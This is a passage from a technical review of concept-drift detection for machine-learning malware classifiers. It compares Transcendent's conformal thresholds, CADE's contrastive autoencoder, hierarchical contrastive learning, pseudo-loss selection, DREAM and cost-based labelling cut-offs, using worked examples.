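Jordaney then added the rejected apps, with their correct labels, to the training data and tested the new classifier on another 9,000 apps from Marvin. Recall reached 0.94, with 87 benign apps wrongly flagged. This is a large improvement, but it took 2,627 labels, more than a year's worth at 200 a month.

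He also set thresholds on the SVM's probabilities for comparison, using the first quartile for both methods. Transcend accepted 40% of the malicious apps. The classifier was right about 90% of those and wrong about all the malicious apps that Transcend rejected. The probability threshold accepted only 12% of the malicious apps, and the classifier was right about 67% of those and 32% of the rejected ones.

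Barbero and colleagues later showed that the test was too easy. Joining two separately collected datasets had produced a sudden difference between training and test malware. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was 697, compared with an average of 190 for apps that one source had collected over five years. The test set was also half malware, a far higher share than in a real app store.

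### Cheaper calibration

The original Transcend was also very slow. To calibrate, it took each training sample in turn, trained a new classifier on all the others and computed the sample's p-value. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their improved version, Transcendent, offers three alternatives.

The inductive variant splits the training data once, into a part that trains the classifier and a part that serves as the calibration set. It needs only one model, but the classifier never learns from the calibration samples, and the results can depend on the split.

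The cross-conformal variant divides the training data into ten equal folds and trains ten models, each on nine folds, with the remaining fold as its calibration set. Transcendent accepts the prediction for a new sample if more than half of the ten models accept it. An operator can change the required number of votes after deployment, for example to reject more predictions when a missed attack would be very harmful. Requiring all ten votes eventually led Transcendent to reject every app.

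The approximate transductive variant also leaves out one fold at a time, but it pools the ten sets of p-values and uses one final classifier trained on all the data. It assumes that removing a whole fold changes the classifier about as little as removing one sample.

In a trial on Windows files that was small enough for Barbero and colleagues to run the original method, the average F1 on accepted files was 0.97 for the original, 0.94 for the inductive variant and 1.00 for the cross-conformal one. The two variants therefore appear to reduce computation with little loss in F1.

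Barrett and colleagues reduce the computation further by training one model on all the data and using it to compute the calibration scores for every fold. This takes little more time than ordinary training, but the calibration samples are then part of the training data. They will tend to score as less strange than new samples of the same kind, so the method is likely to raise more false alarms than the threshold implies.

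### Four years of Android apps

For their main experiment, Barbero and colleagues used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps dated from January 2014 to December 2018, taken from AndroZoo, a large research archive. They trained and calibrated a Drebin classifier on the 2014 apps, then tested it without updates on each of the following 48 months, using thresholds that rejected at most 15% of apps during calibration. The F1 figures below are averages over those 48 months.

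| Variant | Processor time (hours) | F1 without rejection | F1 on accepted apps, credibility thresholds | F1 on accepted apps, probability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 12 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | about 36 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Approximate transductive | 46 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Credibility thresholds raised F1 a great deal, while probability thresholds helped little, and not at all in the inductive case. Adding a confidence threshold raised the inductive variant's F1 from 0.76 to 0.89 but made little difference to the other variants. With the inductive and approximate transductive variants, F1 on accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years, about twice as long as without rejection.

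These F1 scores leave out the malware that Transcendent rejected, which counts as neither found nor missed. The gain is real only if someone examines the rejected apps. Rejections averaged 26 a day and became more common as the classifier aged. Examining 26 apps would take about an hour a day at the two and a quarter minutes that the Windows analysts needed for a quick verdict. That is almost 800 apps a month, about four times a budget of 200.

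Barbero and colleagues also report that the F1 on rejected apps was zero for two of the variants. F1 counts correct "malware" labels and ignores correct "benign" ones, so a score of zero means only that the classifier missed all the rejected malware, not that it would have misclassified every rejected app, as they conclude. Over the five years, the data contained about 14 malicious apps a day, so roughly 12 or more of the 26 daily rejections must have been benign. The classifier had probably labelled many of those correctly, and an analyst would have reviewed them for nothing.

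Barbero and colleagues repeated the test with other file types and classifiers. They ran a classifier built from decision trees on Windows programs from 2017, in which a burst of new malware arrived in the sixth month. Transcendent rejected more files when the burst arrived, and the F1 on accepted files held up, while probability thresholds rejected many correct predictions. On the five weeks of PDF files, probability thresholds worked much better than they had on the Android apps. An operator whose data changes slowly may therefore find the classifier's own confidence good enough.

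### Dependence on the nonconformity measure

The main objection to conformal evaluation is that it can be no better than its nonconformity measure. Within one predicted class, with a fixed calibration set, a sample with a higher nonconformity score never gets a higher p-value. Converting an SVM's margins into p-values therefore keeps the apps in each class in the same order. A probability computed from the margin also keeps that order, so an operator who set a separate probability threshold for each class could in principle reject exactly the same apps.

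If so, the advantage over probabilities in these experiments probably came from where the calibration placed the thresholds, how the probabilities were computed and, in the cross-conformal variant, the votes of ten models. The common scale is still useful because a credibility of 0.02 means the same thing in every class, so an operator can rank samples from 50 malware families in one list, which raw margins don't allow.

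The p-value can reveal only the strangeness that the measure captures. In 2014, for example, an SVM confidently classified the malware family Mecor as benign. Suppose such an app lies well inside the benign region, and 64 of the 100 benign calibration apps lie closer to the boundary. Measured by distance from the boundary, its credibility is 0.64, and no sensible threshold would reject it. If the measure were instead the distance to the nearest known benign apps, the same app might be stranger than 99 of the 100, with a credibility of 0.01.

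*CITADEL* (2025) compares several ways of choosing samples for retraining and gives some support to the objection. With a budget of 400 labels, choosing samples by Transcendent's credibility scored 78.9 out of 100, while an SVM that chose its own least certain predictions scored 88.9. But Transcendent is a method for rejecting predictions, and a sample's low credibility does not necessarily mean that labeling it will improve the next model. Barbero and colleagues had already criticized the comparison in CADE for using an arbitrary measure and leaving out the thresholds.

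Their reply to the objection is that conformal evaluation can wrap any classifier, so an operator can replace a poor nonconformity measure without replacing the classifier. They also suggest that, before deployment, the operator compare the p-values of correct and incorrect predictions on the calibration data. If the two groups overlap heavily, the measure is unsuitable. This check will catch a plainly bad measure, but it is weaker evidence about future drift, because the calibration set contains no examples of it. A margin that separates last year's errors well can still fail on a new family like Mecor.

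The reply shows that conformal evaluation and better drift scores are complementary. For example, Barbero and colleagues suggest building a stronger measure from the features CADE learns, which place members of the same class close together and make outliers easier to detect.

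## Flagging samples by distance from the training classes

A distance score measures how far a new sample lies from each known class, so it can be high for a program that fits none of them. Softmax confidence only compares the classes with one another, and it often stays high for such a program. It is hard to find a distance that keeps members of a class close together and samples from outside the class far away.

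### Why raw distance fails

Most of Drebin's features are yes-or-no facts about an app. Yang and colleagues began their Android experiments with between 5,055 and 7,296 of these features, and each app has only a small share of them. For yes-or-no features, the Euclidean distance between two apps is the square root of the number of features on which they differ.

Raw Euclidean distance can place an app closer to a member of an unrelated family than to a member of its own. For example, two apps from one family might share 10 features tied to their malicious behaviour, while each has 60 incidental features of its own, such as the addresses of advertising servers. They differ on 120 features, so they are 11.0 apart. An app from an unrelated family, with 10 other malicious features and 60 incidental ones, differs from the first app on 140 features and is 11.8 away. A third member of the first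 family, with 100 incidental features, differs from the first app on 160 features and is 12.6 away, which is farther than the unrelated app.

Every incidental feature adds as much to the distance as a malicious one, and when there are thousands of sparse features, the incidental ones account for most of the distance. Yang and colleagues dropped the features that hardly varied, which left about 1,000, but an app's distance from the nearest class centre still did not clearly separate new families from known ones.

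### How CADE learns a distance

CADE uses the labels in the training data to learn which differences matter. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network separate from the classifier. The first half, the encoder, compresses a sample's features x into a short list of numbers, its code. For the Android apps the code has seven numbers. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the code, and x̂ is its attempt. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

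mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × mean of [(1 − y) × d² + y × max(0, m − d)²]

The first mean averages the reconstruction error over single samples. The second averages the contrastive loss over pairs of samples, where d is the distance between the two codes and y is 0 if the samples belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Yang and colleagues set the margin m to 10 and the weight λ to 0.1.

Two samples of the same class at distance 3 add 9 to the contrastive loss, so training pulls them together. Two samples of different classes at distance 4 add (10 − 4)² = 36, so training pushes them apart, and beyond distance 10 they add nothing. Each class therefore forms a tight group. The reconstruction error encourages the encoder to keep features that do not separate the known families, since one of those features may distinguish a new family.

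With the trained encoder, CADE scores samples as follows:

1. Average the codes of each class's training samples to get the class's centre, or centroid.
2. Measure the distance from each training sample to its own centroid, and take the median of these distances for each class.
3. Work out how far each distance is from that median, take the median of the results, and multiply it by 1.4826. This is the class's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of its usual spread.
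4. For a new sample, compute a score for every class: |distance to the centroid − the class's median distance| ÷ the class's MAD.
5. Keep the smallest of these scores as the drift score, and flag the sample if it exceeds 3.5.

CADE flags a sample only if it is an outlier of every class. Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) gives each class its own scale, and because the MAD is a median, a few mislabelled or odd training samples barely change it. In a very small class, however, the MAD is unreliable.

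The factor 1.4826 scales the MAD to match the standard deviation when the distances are normally distributed, so a cut-off of 3.5 is roughly three and a half standard deviations from the median distance. Yang and colleagues took this cut-off from common statistical practice. Unlike a credibility threshold, it does not correspond to a particular false alarm rate.

### How a loose class hides a sample

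Taking the minimum over classes has a drawback. Suppose the training samples of class A have a median distance of 1.0 from their centroid and a MAD of 0.2. Class B is much more spread out, with a median of 2.0 and a MAD of 1.0. A new sample lies 1.9 from A's centroid and 4.0 from B's:

- Score for A: |1.9 − 1.0| ÷ 0.2 = 4.5
- Score for B: |4.0 − 2.0| ÷ 1.0 = 2.0

The minimum is 2.0, so CADE does not flag the sample. The sample is a clear outlier of A, the class with the nearer centre, but B is so spread out that the sample could belong to it. With more classes, it is more likely that at least one is spread out enough to prevent a flag.

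Two later methods, from Guldemir and colleagues and from *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025), avoid the problem by comparing a sample only with the nearest centre. Both split the training data into clusters, with several clusters per family where needed, and remove outliers. They assign a new sample to the nearest cluster only if it is no farther from the centre than that cluster's farthest remaining member. If A's farthest member were at 1.6, this rule would flag the sample at 1.9 regardless of B. But a single extreme training sample left after outlier removal sets the limit for its whole cluster.

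The absolute value in step 4 also marks samples that are unusually close to a centre. A sample exactly on A's centroid scores |0 − 1.0| ÷ 0.2 = 5.0 for A, and CADE flags it if it is also an outlier of every other class. Such a flag might be useful if A consisted of two variants with empty space between them, because the centroid would fall in that space. Otherwise it is a false alarm, which an operator could prevent by counting only distances above the median.

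In practice the harm is limited, because CADE ranks flagged samples by plain distance to the nearest centroid, farthest first, rather than by drift score. A sample flagged for being too close to a centroid therefore goes to the bottom of the list, and analysts with a fixed budget will probably never reach it.

### Tests with families left out of training

Yang and colleagues took 3,317 Android apps from eight malware families, trained CADE on seven of the families and put the eighth only in the test data. They repeated this with each family as the unseen one. They did the same with 130,702 network flows, made up of normal traffic and three kinds of attack. In their supplement, they report that an ordinary neural network correctly classified more than 99.7% of test samples from known classes, but its average accuracy fell to 62% on the apps and 56% on the flows once the test data included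 the unseen class.

They then simulated an analyst working down each ranked list, counting a flag as correct if the sample came from the unseen class. Inspection effort is the number of samples the analyst looks at, divided by the number of unseen-class samples in the test data.

| Score | F1, apps | Effort, apps | F1, network flows | Effort, network flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
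| Softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

The plain autoencoder has the same layers as CADE but trains without the contrastive loss, so most of the gap between 0.72 and 0.96 comes from using the labels. Yang and colleagues report that, for the Iconosys family, an analyst using CADE's list found almost every app within the first 150 samples, and more than 97% of the samples inspected were Iconosys. With Transcend's list, the analyst had to inspect 350 samples to find most of the Iconosys apps, and more than half of the samples inspected were irrelevant.

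Each F1 in the table is the highest that any stopping point on the list would give. An analyst would notice false alarms piling up but could not choose the best stopping point exactly. The figures therefore measure how well each score ranks samples and give little evidence of how well the 3.5 cut-off works.

Softmax probability did nearly as well as CADE on the apps, without extra computation. CADE's clear advantage was on the network flows, where the other scores were erratic. Transcend's F1 was 0.997 when the unseen attack was a flood of web requests, but the spread of its results implies that it missed one of the other two attacks almost completely. Barbero and colleagues' objections to how the researchers set up Transcend also apply here.

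CADE could fail in the same way. With λ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, its average F1 on the flows fell to 0.67, with a spread that again implies two successes and one complete miss. Changing m from 10 to 5 or 15 gave averages of 0.72 and 0.77, respectively. These changes mattered much less on the apps. An operator cannot tune the settings on a family that does not exist yet. The best substitute is to leave out known families one at a time, as Yang and colleagues did.

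On the apps, CADE did worst when the unseen family was FakeInstaller, the largest. By the time the analyst had found every FakeInstaller sample, only 82% of the inspected samples belonged to that family. CADE flagged many later variants of GingerMaster and Plankton because the split by date had left few early examples of those families in the training data. These count as false alarms in the test, but an analyst may well want to see them, since a classifier can easily misjudge a changed form of known malware.

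Variants also caused errors in a larger test. The security company Blue Hexagon supplied 20,613 malicious Windows programs from 395 families, labelled by its analysts. Yang and colleagues trained on the most common families up to 10 January 2020 and tested on the following month. With 10 known families, CADE reached an F1 of 0.95 and detected 153 of the 160 unseen families. With 15 known families, F1 fell to 0.87 and recall to 0.80, because some new variants of known families lay farther from their class than unseen families did. Transcend scored 0.76 on the same data.

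A company that tracks hundreds of families would want to know whether the decline continues. Yang and colleagues could not test this, because they found no other dataset with enough well-labelled samples per family.

In CADE's short test of changes within known classes, an SVM trained on the Drebin collection had an F1 of 0.70 on newer apps from Marvin. Labelling 150 apps that CADE selected and retraining on them raised F1 to 0.92, compared with 0.76 for 150 apps that Transcend selected. Barbero and colleagues found this pairing of two separately collected datasets too easy, so CADE's gain would probably be smaller on a gradually changing stream.

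All of this malware was also written before CADE existed. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) point out in *Learn to Adapt* that adversaries may shape their inputs to avoid being flagged.

### Explaining a flag by its features

A flag is more useful to an analyst if it comes with a reason. CADE explains each flag with a small set of features. It finds the class nearest to the flagged sample, then the training sample closest to that class's centroid. It then searches for the features whose values, when copied from this training sample into the flagged one, would move the flagged sample's code as close as possible to the centroid. A penalty on the number of copied features keeps the set small.

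Yang and colleagues chose to explain the distance because the usual approach, finding the features that would move a sample across the decision boundary, worked badly. Drifting samples lie so far outside the known classes that changing a few features rarely moves them across, and the search gets no feedback on which features help.

With FakeDoc as the unseen family, the average distance to the nearest centroid was 5.4. Copying the features that CADE selected, about 45 out of more than 1,000, reduced it to 0.07. Copying the same number of random features left it at 5.4, and the boundary method reduced it only to 4.0. CADE's method was weaker on network flows, where it reduced the distance from 11.7 to 2.3 and brought only 1.4% of the altered flows back under the detection cut-off, compared with 98% of the apps.

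For one FakeDoc app, the nearest known family was GingerMaster. CADE selected 42 features, 27 of which the app had, and many of these concerned reading, writing and sending text messages. This is consistent with published reports, which describe FakeDoc as malware that signs victims up to paid services by text message.

These tests measured distances and compared features with published reports. They did not measure whether the explanations helped analysts work faster or make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the cost of a label.

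The network test also had a weakness. In one explanation, Yang and colleagues found the flow's timestamp among the 18 features that distinguished an unseen attack from the nearest known one. The timestamp shows only that the two attacks happened at different times, so CADE may have recognised some new attacks partly by their date. In deployment, every new flow has a new date, even if nothing else about it has changed.

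### Keeping new malware away from benign apps

CADE's contrastive loss separates two malware families as strongly as it separates malware from benign software, so nothing in the training teaches the encoder that malware families have something in common. The Android family tests did not reveal this problem because they contained no benign apps. It appeared in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, where the encoder trained with CADE's kind of loss placed about half of the admogo apps in or near the benign region.

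Their remedy, hierarchical contrastive learning, distinguishes three kinds of pairs. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with d as the distance between two codes and m as a fixed margin, the loss for each app is the sum of three averages:

- max(0, d − m) over loosely similar pairs, meaning two benign apps or two malicious apps from different families
- d over pairs from the same malware family
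- max(0, 2m − d) over pairs of one malicious and one benign app

The table compares this with CADE's contrastive loss for a few pairs, using m = 10 in both.

| Pair | Distance | CADE's loss | Hierarchical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same malware family | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Two benign apps | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Two malware families | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Two malware families | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| One malicious, one benign app | 15 | 0 | 5 |

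CADE's loss pushes apart the two malware families at distance 4. The hierarchical loss leaves them in place and pulls them together only if their distance exceeds 10. With the hierarchical loss, malware tends to form one large group, well away from the benign apps, with a smaller cluster for each family. A new family is more likely to fall within that group. Because the loss averages each kind of pair separately, the many benign pairs do not outweigh the few malicious ones.

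Chen and colleagues also put the classifier in the same network. It takes the code as input, and the two parts train together on the hierarchical loss plus an ordinary classification loss.

The method needs a family name for every malicious app, which makes each label more expensive because a quick verdict often doesn't include one. Chen and colleagues labeled apps without a family "unknown". If the loss treats "unknown" as a family, it pulls unrelated malware tightly together.

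### The pseudo-loss score

Chen and colleagues choose apps for labelling using an uncertainty score designed for a network that learns from pairs of apps. The score, which they call the pseudo-loss, is the training loss of a new app, computed with the classifier's predicted label in place of the missing true one. For an ordinary classification loss, the pseudo-loss is minus the logarithm of the highest class probability, so it ranks apps exactly as softmax confidence does.

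To compute the hierarchical loss, they find the new app's nearest neighbours in the training set and compare its predicted label with their true labels. Neighbours with the same label contribute max(0, d − m) and those with the opposite label contribute max(0, 2m − d), and each group is averaged separately. The term for pairs from the same family drops out because the classifier does not predict a family. The final score is this loss plus a weighted classification pseudo-loss.

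With m = 10 again, an app that the classifier labels benign might have as its five nearest neighbours three benign apps at distances 6, 8 and 12 and two malicious apps at 8 and 10. The benign neighbours contribute an average of 0.7 to the score and the malicious ones 11, for a total of 11.7. If all five neighbours were benign, the total would be 0 if they were within 10 and 14 if they were all 24 away. The score is therefore high both for an app between the two groups and for one far from everything. But a malicious app deep inside the benign group still scores close to zero.

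This score differs from one that only measures how unusual an app is. In one of the paper's examples, two changed apps from a known family, fakeinst, lay close to malicious training apps and scored low, so they used none of the labelling budget. The classifier would probably label them correctly anyway. An app from a new family, umpay, lay between the benign and malicious groups and scored high.

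### Results at 200 labels a month

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on apps from July 2013 to December 2018 and on a newer collection from July 2020 to December 2021. The table shows monthly averages with 200 labels a month. The first three columns of figures cover the older apps.

| Selection method | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged | F1 | F1, newer apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
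| Hierarchical classifier, pseudo-loss | 9.4% | 0.48% | 0.927 | 0.805 |
| Transcendent's credibility on hierarchical codes | 13.5% | 0.52% | 0.902 | 0.803 |
| CADE, as improved by Chen and colleagues | 11.8% | 0.80% | 0.900 | 0.712 |
| SVM, its least certain predictions | 14.1% | 0.86% | 0.885 | 0.702 |
| SVM, apps selected by CADE | 21.7% | 0.67% | 0.845 | 0.591 |

In a month with 400 malicious and 3,600 benign apps, switching from the SVM's own uncertainty to the new method would reduce the number of missed malicious apps from 56 to 38, and benign apps misclassified as malware from 31 to 17.

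The published form of CADE did worse than selecting the samples the SVM was least certain about. Most of the stream is benign, so the apps farthest from the training classes are probably often unusual benign ones that do little to improve the classifier. Chen and colleagues improved CADE by feeding its codes to a neural network classifier, and by continuing to train last month's model instead of training a new one from scratch.

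The new encoder and the new score both helped. On the older apps, the two together reached an F1 of 0.927, against 0.915 for the hierarchical classifier with ordinary uncertainty and 0.916 for the pseudo-loss with an encoder that ignored the hierarchy. On the newer apps, the pseudo-loss usually beat the credibility score, by 0.80 to 0.69 with 50 labels a month, but both scores did equally well at 200 labels.

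For an operator, needing fewer labels may matter more than the gain in F1. On the older apps, the new method reached an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400. At two and a quarter minutes per label, this would save about 13 hours a month, minus the extra time spent naming families.

### Whether the detector should use the classifier

CADE's autoencoder trains without any information from the classifier it monitors. *DREAM* (He, Lei et al., 2024) argues that it can therefore miss changes in the patterns the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier may recognise a family mainly by its permission to send text messages. A new variant with 40 different web addresses may lie far from the family's centroid even though the classifier still labels it correctly. If a variant drops only the permission, the classifier will miss it, but it may stay close to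 the centroid.

To test existing scores, He and colleagues collected 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2020 and counted an app as drifting if the classifier got it wrong. They measured each score by the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, so random scoring would give 0.5. The averages for 2016 to 2020 were 0.647 for softmax probability, 0.660 for Transcendent, 0.645 for CADE and 0.667 for the pseudo-loss.

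He and colleagues read this order as evidence that a detector needs to use the classifier, but CADE and softmax probability differ by only 0.002. CADE's drop from 0.721 on 2016 apps to 0.487 on 2020 apps, slightly worse than guessing, is more striking. Apparently, a detector that learned its distances from old data also goes out of date and needs retraining along with the classifier.

The changes to the pseudo-loss are better evidence for the argument. In the first comparison, the score came from a substitute classifier trained alongside the encoder. Averaging the classification loss over an app's neighbours raised the result from 0.667 to 0.709. Also switching to the real classifier raised it to 0.731, so the switch accounted for about a third of the total gain.

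The DREAM detector keeps CADE's autoencoder but runs the real classifier on each sample twice, once in its original form and once as rebuilt by the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on familiar samples should rebuild an unfamiliar one badly, in ways that change the classifier's answer. The drift score adds the classifier's uncertainty about the original to a measure of how far the two outputs disagree. Suppose the classifier gives two apps a probability of 0.95 of being malware, and gives their rebuilt versions 0.94 and 0.40. Softmax confidence is the same for both apps, but the disagreement term is about 0.20 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Once running, DREAM needs no training data, whereas the pseudo-loss has to search for neighbours.

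On the misclassified apps, DREAM averaged 0.791. He and colleagues repeated the tests with unseen families, using two datasets and three kinds of classifier. DREAM's average was 8% to 16% higher than those of CADE, Transcendent and softmax probability. CADE did about as well as DREAM with the simple classifier on Drebin features, but DREAM did better with classifiers that read sequences of program instructions or patterns of calls to Android functions. An operator with a simple classifier may therefore gain little from using DREAM instead of CADE.

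DREAM also requires more work from the analyst. Part of its code represents ten named behaviours, such as stealing private information or controlling the phone remotely, and the analyst corrects both the family and the behaviours of each selected app. DREAM then updates the classifier and the detector together. With 20 labelled apps from unseen families and Drebin features, the updated classifier reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for ordinary retraining on labels alone. With 100 apps, the scores were 0.98 and 0.92. When a tenth of the labels were wrong, a realistic rate for quick expert verdicts, DREAM reached 0.95 with 50 apps and ordinary retraining reached 0.82.

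The comparison measures effort in apps rather than hours. He and colleagues took each family's behaviours from published threat reports. No such reports will exist for a family that appeared last week, so an analyst would have to work out its behaviours. At an hour per app, 20 apps would take 20 hours, while 100 quick verdicts would take less than four, or somewhat more if the analyst also had to name each family.

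## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed drift and analyst capacity

A drift score only ranks samples. The operator still has to decide how many of the top-ranked samples the experts should label, and the best cutoff depends on how common drift is, what labels cost, and how much harm missed drift does.

### Two cut-offs for the same month

Suppose 10,000 samples arrive in a month and 200 of them are drifting. With a loose cut-off, the detector flags 90% of the drifting samples and 5% of the others. The experts receive 670 samples, of which 180 (27%) are drifting, and the detector misses 20 drifting samples. With a strict cut-off, the detector flags 60% of the drifting samples and 1% of the others. The experts receive only 218 samples, of which 120 (55%) are drifting, but the detector misses 80.

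Almost three out of four flags from the loose cut-off are false, even though its false alarm rate is only 5%. It flags nearly all the drifting samples, but there are 49 ordinary samples for every drifting one, so 5% of the ordinary samples is a larger number. The share of flags that are false therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of drifting samples in the data. The table applies the same two cut-offs to months with more or less drift.

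| Drifting samples in 10,000 | Flags, loose cut-off | Share drifting | Flags, strict cut-off | Share drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 517 | 3% | 112 | 11% |
| 200 | 670 | 27% | 218 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 82% | 1,280 | 94% |

Drift samples are often much more common in published tests than in a real stream. In CADE's Android tests, for example, unseen families made up nearly 40% of the test apps on average, judging by the 62% accuracy of an ordinary classifier, which always gets those families wrong. At that base rate, 92% of the flags from the loose cut-off would be correct. In a month with 2% drift, the precision would be much lower, even if the detector worked as well as it did in the test.

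### Pricing labels and misses

Let c be the cost of one label and m the cost of a drifting sample that nobody labels. The loose cut-off costs 670c + 20m and the strict one 218c + 80m. The loose cut-off uses 452 more labels and avoids 60 misses, so it is cheaper if a miss costs more than about 7.5 labels (452 ÷ 60). The table gives the total cost of four policies in units of c.

| Policy | If a miss costs 4 labels | If a miss costs 20 labels |
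|---|---|---|
| Label nothing | 800 | 4,000 |
| Strict cut-off | 538 | 1,818 |
| Loose cut-off | 750 | 1,070 |
| Label everything | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single sample. If q is the chance that the sample is drifting, leaving it unlabelled costs q × m on average, and labelling it costs c. Labelling pays when q × m is greater than c, so the operator should flag a sample when

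q > c ÷ m

If missing a drift sample is as bad as using 4 labels, the operator should flag samples with more than a 25% chance of drifting. If it is as bad as using 20 labels, the threshold falls to 5%. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for deciding when a classifier should withhold its prediction, and Herzog and colleagues cite it as the model for their own rejection quota.

The rule applies to the last sample flagged, so the average over all flags can be misleading. Suppose a miss costs five labels, so that the rule requires a flagged sample to have at least a 20% chance of drifting. Of all the samples that the loose cut-off flags, 27% are drifting. But of the 452 that the strict cut-off would not have flagged, only 60 are drifting, or 13%. Counting both labels and misses, the loose cut-off costs the equivalent of 770 labels, against 618 for the strict one.

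To use the rule, the operator has to turn a drift score into a probability. A conformal p-value is not that probability, which also depends on the base rate of drift and on how many drifting samples get an equally low p-value. One way to estimate the probability is to sort past labelled samples into bands by score and calculate the share of each band that was drifting. These estimates are rough. If 6 of 50 samples in a band were drifting, the estimate is 12%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

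The estimates also go out of date. If the number of drifting samples doubles to 400, the band between the two cut-offs holds 120 drifting samples and 384 ordinary ones, so the chance of drift there rises from 13% to 24%. The rule then gives a looser cut-off in the months when the experts are busiest.

The harm from missing a drifting sample is harder to estimate than the time needed to label one, which ranges from a couple of minutes for a quick verdict to several days for a full analysis. A miss does no immediate harm if the classifier still labels the sample correctly, but an undetected backdoor could do a great deal. The harm also depends on the other samples in the month, because the first label from a new family is far more useful than the hundredth.

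A false alarm takes up the expert's time and can also delay a decision, for example while a legitimate app waits for review. Barbero and colleagues call the cost of withholding a decision the quarantine cost, and distinguish it from the labelling cost. Both costs fall if the operator can start with a mild response. In their example, a site that looks for fake accounts asks the owner of a doubtful account to solve a CAPTCHA, and asks for proof of identity only when the prediction is reliable. A mild first check like this lowers c, which justifies a looser cut-off.

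The rule may also require more labels than the experts can provide. If a label takes two and a quarter minutes and a miss causes two hours of clean-up, the rule flags every sample with more than a 1.9% chance of drifting. This threshold is just below the base rate in the example, so even labelling all 10,000 samples would save time, with 375 hours of labelling against 400 hours of clean-up. Few teams have 375 hours to spare, so the best they can do is start with the samples most likely to be drifting and stop when time runs out. They can then use the rule to judge whether more staff would be worth the money. If the last sample they reach has a 40% chance of drifting and a miss costs as much as ten labels, one more label would save four times what it costs.

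### Fixed constants

Estimating these costs and probabilities takes work, and most published systems set the cut-off in simpler ways. The simplest is a constant, such as the 3.5 that CADE uses. It needs no labelled drift, but its false alarm rate is hard to predict.

In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) use a classifier to identify 21 types of smart home device, such as speakers and cameras, from records of network traffic. Each record, or flow, has 22 measurements, such as the number of packets and the average time between them. For each device type and measurement, their detector finds the rarest values, up to 1% of the training distribution. It flags a flow if any measurement has one of these values for the predicted device.

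A 1% false alarm rate per measurement produces a much higher rate per flow. If the 22 measurements were independent, the detector would flag 1 − 0.99²², or 20%, of ordinary flows. In practice, it flagged 29% of the correctly classified flows in the first six months after training. Over two years without updates, it flagged an average of 51% of the correctly classified flows and 77% of the misclassified ones. Many of the flagged flows had changed, but the classifier still identified the device correctly.

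Changing the constant did not solve the problem, because the score separates errors from correct predictions poorly. At 0.1% instead of 1%, the detector found 65% of the errors and flagged 42% of the correct predictions. At 10%, it found 95% and flagged 74%. Raising the constant from 1% to 10% flagged another 18 of every 100 errors and another 23 of every 100 correct predictions. These additional flags contained a smaller share of errors than the traffic as a whole, so labelling random flows would have found more errors for the same effort.

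### Searching labelled calibration data

Transcendent sets its thresholds by trial and error on labelled data from before deployment. On each try, it draws a random credibility threshold between 0 and 1 for each class and applies the thresholds to the calibration apps. It keeps them if they reject less than 15% of all apps and give the best F1 so far on the accepted apps. It stops after 100,000 tries, or after 3,000 in a row without improvement.

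The threshold search needs a limit on rejections, because otherwise it could reach a near-perfect F1 by accepting only a few very safe predictions. Barbero and colleagues set the limit at 15% with the experts' capacity in mind. On their data, this meant rejecting about 20 apps a day, well below the 80 a day that Miller and colleagues estimated an average company could label.

Random search is much faster than trying every combination, but it can give worse thresholds. In a test with one month of training data, 10,000 random tries and an exhaustive search of 1.3 million combinations both reached an F1 of 0.99 on accepted apps, and neither accepted a "benign" label for a malicious app. But the exhaustive search cut the number of benign apps wrongly labelled malware from 3,529 to 2,187, while the random search cut it only to 3,259. Barbero and colleagues saw no significant difference between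 the two searches, which is true for F1. An operator who mainly wants fewer false alarms should make that the goal of the search.

The limit on rejections also holds only for the calibration data, and the average after deployment was 26 a day instead of 20. Barbero and colleagues consider this desirable as long as the rejected predictions would have been wrong. They also tried the reverse search, for the fewest rejections that still gave an F1 of at least 0.8. Rejections then stayed below 10%, but the F1 on accepted apps started near 0.8 and declined. With either search, drift pushed one of the two quantities past its calibrated limit, so they advise operators to settle for a rough figure.

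Repeating the search after deployment would help, but Herzog and colleagues point out that the new labels are unsuitable for it. Experts label only the samples with the highest drift scores, which are not representative of the samples the classifier accepts. An operator repeating the search would also have to pay for labels on a random sample of ordinary apps.

### Fixed numbers and rolling cut-offs

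A fixed monthly number of labels, such as the 200 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, needs no calibration. It matches the cost rule when capacity is the only constraint, but it doesn't depend on whether the 200th sample is worth labelling or the 201st would have been.

The operator also has to wait until the end of the month to rank the samples. A system that withholds doubtful predictions as they arrive needs a cut-off in advance. Herzog and colleagues compute one from past scores without labels. To refer about 400 apps a month, they collect the scores of all apps from the previous six months and set the cut-off at the 2,400th largest, which would have referred an average of 400 apps a month over that period. At the end of each month, they add its scores, drop the oldest month's and compute a new cut-off.

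The regular updates matter because a fixed cut-off keeps the number of referrals steady only if the scores and the number of arrivals stay the same. In their data, arrivals fell from about 5,600 apps a month to 1,700. They tested 16 combinations of classifier and score with a fixed cut-off designed for 400 referrals a month, and the actual averages ranged from 104 to 1,159. The rolling cut-off came closer to 400 for most combinations, though several still missed it by a wide margin.

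### What happens in an outbreak

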